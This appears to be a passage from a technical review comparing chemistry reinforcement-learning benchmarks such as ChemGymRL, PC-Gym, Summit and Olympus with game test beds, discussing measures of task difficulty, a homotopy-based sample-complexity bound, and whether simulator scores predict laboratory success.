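*ChemGymRL* includes a table of existing test beds for nine research areas. Atari games appear in five of them, including hierarchical RL and learning from demonstrations. Sokoban is listed under learning a model of the task, and Minecraft and StarCraft II under learning from a series of increasingly difficult tasks. *ChemGymRL* argues for chemistry on the grounds that games tend to pose specific challenges, while a real-world problem combines many of them.

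### Could a simulator add the missing difficulties?

ChemGymRL's modular design lets researchers add measurement penalties and more realistic chemistry later. A limit on attempts would also be easy to add, as Atari 100k shows. But a new penalty doesn't always make a task harder. If each spectrum in the Wurtz reaction lowered the score by 0.01 points, an agent could stop taking spectra without losing anything, because the best policy repeats the same action whatever the spectrum shows. To make spectra worth the penalty, the designers would also have to vary the reaction between episodes.

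A better argument is that the difficulties are harder to overcome in combination, because the remedy for one often depends on the absence of another. Go-Explore dealt with rare rewards most efficiently by restoring saved states. AlphaStar's developers made hidden information easier to handle by using both players' information during training. Averaging 100 repeats reduces random error to a tenth, but a laboratory that can afford 1,200 experiments could then test only 12 recipes.

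This is a good reason to expect a real laboratory to be harder than a game with only one or two of the properties. It doesn't apply to ChemGymRL, where resets are instant, measurements are free and attempts are almost unlimited, so the usual remedies still work. ChemWorld comes closer to the full combination, but its paper leaves comparisons between agents for later work, so we can't yet tell from its results how hard the combination is.

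### Controlling a chemical plant

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, simulate a different kind of chemical work, in which the agent keeps an industrial process running at a desired setting. They tested four processes:

- a stirred tank in which one substance turns into another while cooling water controls the temperature
- a five-stage column that moves a dissolved substance from a liquid into a gas
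- a vessel in which potassium sulfate crystallises
- four connected water tanks, in which two pumps control the levels

At every step, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the square of its distance from the target, so it can tell immediately whether it is getting closer. It also gets a slightly noisy reading at every step without penalty. The standard task therefore has no sparse reward, penalty for measurement or open outcome, though users can define a sparse reward.

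Bloor and colleagues trained SAC, PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the forerunner of TD3, for 50,000 steps each. They compared the three agents with a controller that has a perfect model of the process and knows its exact state. The table shows how far each agent's median return fell short of this controller's, on a normalised scale. The last column shows how long 50,000 steps would take in a real plant.

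| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO | Real time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stirred tank | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 14 days |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 | 5.7 years |
| Crystallisation | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 | 5.7 years |
| Four water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 | 10 days |

No algorithm was best on every task. PPO, the best algorithm in ChemGymRL, did very badly on the extraction column, where SAC almost matched the perfect controller. The four water tanks, which involve no chemistry, produced the largest gaps. Whether a task involves chemistry is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to learn.

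These figures come from a single random training seed, so another run could change the ranking. Part of each gap may also be impossible to close, because the agents see noisy readings and the perfect controller doesn't. Bloor and colleagues add that their results don't show how the algorithms would perform with few samples or while learning on a running plant.

PC-Gym includes safety limits, which the published ChemGymRL tasks lack. In one test, the temperature of the stirred tank had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin. A DDPG agent without a penalty broke this limit in about 7% of episodes, and one with a penalty did so in 0.03%. The safer agent controlled the concentration slightly less well.

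### Choosing the next recipe

Summit and Olympus are benchmarks for choosing experiments. The algorithm proposes a complete recipe, receives a result and proposes another. It doesn't work through a chain of steps within an experiment or decide what to measure, so these benchmarks leave out much of what makes RL necessary. But they test how much an algorithm can achieve with few experiments, which ChemGymRL doesn't.

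*Summit* (2020) compares strategies for optimising chemical reactions. Bayesian optimization did very well across its virtual reactions, while many strategies that chemists commonly use failed to find the best conditions. One benchmark, described in Summit's *Already Implemented Benchmarks*, simulates a reaction that attaches aniline to another molecule. The algorithm chooses the temperature, reaction time, catalyst, base and amount of base, and a model trained on published experiments predicts the outcome.

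In *Olympus*, Häse, Aldeghi and colleagues (2020) take a similar approach to a wider range of experiments. They collected ten sets of laboratory results, each with three to six adjustable settings, and trained a neural network to imitate each set. Each network's output varies slightly when the same settings are repeated, as real measurements do. The original version offers 18 algorithms for planning experiments, none of them RL methods, and uses random search as a baseline. *Olympus, enhanced* (2023) adds categorical settings, such as the choice of solvent, and experiments with several goals.

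Häse and colleagues built Olympus because researchers usually test algorithms for planning experiments on simple mathematical functions, and it is unclear how well those results carry over to noisy experiments. They cite evidence that a poor choice of algorithm can require up to ten times as many experiments. Olympus simulates experiments with neural networks trained on past results, but these networks can be wrong about recipes unlike any in their data, which are often the ones a chemist most wants to explore.

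### What "harder" could mean

The comparison so far is based on counting properties, but a task with one severe difficulty can be harder than one with four mild ones. There are at least three ways to measure difficulty directly, and they can give different results.

One measure of difficulty is the number of samples an agent needs. By this measure, ChemGymRL's reaction bench looks easier than Atari, because PPO learned it in under 300,000 steps, while Atari agents usually get 50 million decisions. But the number depends on the algorithm, and the other algorithms never learned the Wurtz reaction properly.

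Another measure of difficulty is the gap between an agent and the best known policy. The size of this gap depends on which score counts as zero. In the Wurtz reaction, random actions earn a return of 0.44 and the heuristic earns 0.62. An agent that earns 0.53 gets 85% of the heuristic's return, so the task looks nearly solved. On the scale that researchers use for Atari, where random play counts as zero, the same agent scores only 50%. The gap also depends on the reference policy, since an undergraduate's procedure is easier to match than a controller with a perfect model.

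The third is computational complexity, the amount of computing needed to find the best policy when the rules are already known. Sokoban is hard in this sense. The combination lock is easy, because anyone who knows the code can open it at once, but an agent that doesn't know the code needs billions of attempts. Laboratory work often resembles the lock more than Sokoban, because chemists lack information about the reaction more often than they lack computing power.

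### Counting the kinds of path

Beeler proposes a way to relate the number of samples to the structure of a task. Suppose an agent has to sail past an island to reach a harbour, and can pass to the north or the south. Small changes can turn any northern route into any other northern route, but not into a southern one, because the island is in the way. Two routes belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend continuously into the other while its ends stay fixed.

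The agent's route matters because many RL algorithms improve a policy through small changes. An agent that has learned a good northern route may never discover that the southern one is slightly better, because it would have to try something quite different and learn about the southern route separately.

To turn this into mathematics, Beeler replaces the map with a much simpler task. The agent starts at a junction with $L$ corridors, one for each kind of path, and its only decision is which corridor to enter. Once inside, it collects a reward of 1 at every step. After each step it stays with probability $p$ and otherwise moves on to the goal, where the rewards end. The value of choosing a corridor is

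$$Q = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma p}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a corridor with $p = 0.8$ is worth about 3.2 and one with $p = 0.7$ about 2.4. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to estimate them by trying the corridors.

Beeler starts from a result by Azar and colleagues for the case in which all the corridors are equally good. To estimate every value to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, any algorithm needs at least about

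$$T = \frac{N}{8100\,(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{N}{6\delta}$$

samples, provided that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small enough. With one junction, $N$ is $3L$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 340 samples for two corridors and 2,040 for nine. The number of samples therefore grows slightly faster than the number of kinds of path.

Beeler extends this result to corridors of different value and to agents that don't know exactly where they are. An agent that only has to find the best corridor needs less precision, because it can dismiss a clearly bad one after a few tries. Much of the difficulty depends on how close the two best corridors are in value, because the agent needs many samples to tell them apart if they are almost equally good.

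The idea also suggests why long laboratory procedures are hard. Suppose reaction, extraction and distillation each have three possible procedures. An agent that treats the whole job as one task faces $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ combinations, but if it can learn each bench separately, it has only $3 + 3 + 3 = 9$ procedures to compare. Beeler makes this argument about ChemGymRL in words but doesn't calculate a bound for its benches.

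### Limits of the measure

The formula gives the minimum number of samples, so a real algorithm may need far more. It also treats the corridors as unrelated, but a chemist who learns how heat affects a reaction on one route can often use that knowledge on another.

There is also no rigorous method yet for turning a continuous task into a set of corridors. Even with a single island, a ship could circle it once, twice or a hundred times before going on to the harbour. Each of these routes belongs to a different class, so someone has to decide which classes count. Beeler names a rigorous method as future work and says that researchers can use the theory to compare the difficulty of two problems, but not to judge how good a particular solution is.

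A further problem in chemistry is that a bad recipe is usually possible and merely gives a poor result, whereas islands block a ship completely. When the target is product I in ChemGymRL, the agent can hold back A, B or C. It could move gradually from one of these recipes to another through recipes that produce a lot of the unwanted E. Because nothing blocks the way, the measure could count all three recipes as one kind of path, even though an algorithm that makes small changes could get stuck at any of them.

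Beeler's submarine simulation fits the theory, since the submarine reached its target less often and crashed more often when there were more islands. But more islands also leave less open water. And the submarine's policy came from dynamic programming, so the experiment didn't measure how many samples an agent needs to learn.

### The same algorithms on games and chemistry

A direct test would be to train the same algorithms on games and chemistry tasks, with the same number of steps and equal tuning effort. The ChemGymRL, CrystalGym and PC-Gym papers compare algorithms on their own tasks, so their results can't show whether chemistry tasks are harder than games.

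Comparing results from separate papers can be misleading. DQN reached human level in many Atari games but did worse than doing nothing at ChemGymRL's extraction bench. These results don't establish that extraction is harder, because DQN trained for 50 million decisions on each Atari game but only 1 million steps on extraction, and researchers had originally developed it on Atari.

Using an equal number of steps would not make the benchmarks fully comparable, because a step in Atari lasts a fifteenth of a second, while a step in extraction is a whole operation, such as shaking the vessel or draining a layer. A fair comparison would therefore need the whole learning curve for each task, along with scores for random actions and a competent human.

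### Do benchmark scores predict laboratory success?

A simulator can be useful for comparing algorithms even if it predicts yields inaccurately. If it overestimates every yield by ten percentage points, it will still rank the algorithms correctly, which is enough for someone who only wants to choose an algorithm. The simulator must be much more accurate if an agent will carry out the procedure it learned there in a real flask.

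Some evidence comes from *Automated multi-objective reaction optimisation*, in which Müller, Clayton and colleagues built a reaction simulator for comparing algorithms and validated it with an automated experimental system. Such validation is most convincing for tasks like theirs, in which an algorithm chooses the conditions for a known reaction. It provides little evidence about multi-step procedures like those in ChemGymRL, whose developers consider its treatment of solvents too simple for real chemistry.

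Rankings can also change with operating conditions, so the controller with the better benchmark score may be the worse choice for a slightly hotter plant. Bloor and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG to control the stirred tank while the temperature of the incoming liquid varied between 330 and 370 kelvin. Within this range, SAC's average gap from the perfect controller was 77, compared with 139 for DDPG. At 375 kelvin, just 5 degrees above the range, SAC reacted too aggressively and its gap rose to 525, while DDPG's rose to 408.

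Testing whether a benchmark ranks algorithms correctly would take many real experiments. Five algorithms with 50 experiments each, repeated five times to average out luck, would require 1,250 experiments. At 2.5 hours per experiment, the catalyst machine would need about 130 days to cover just one reaction.
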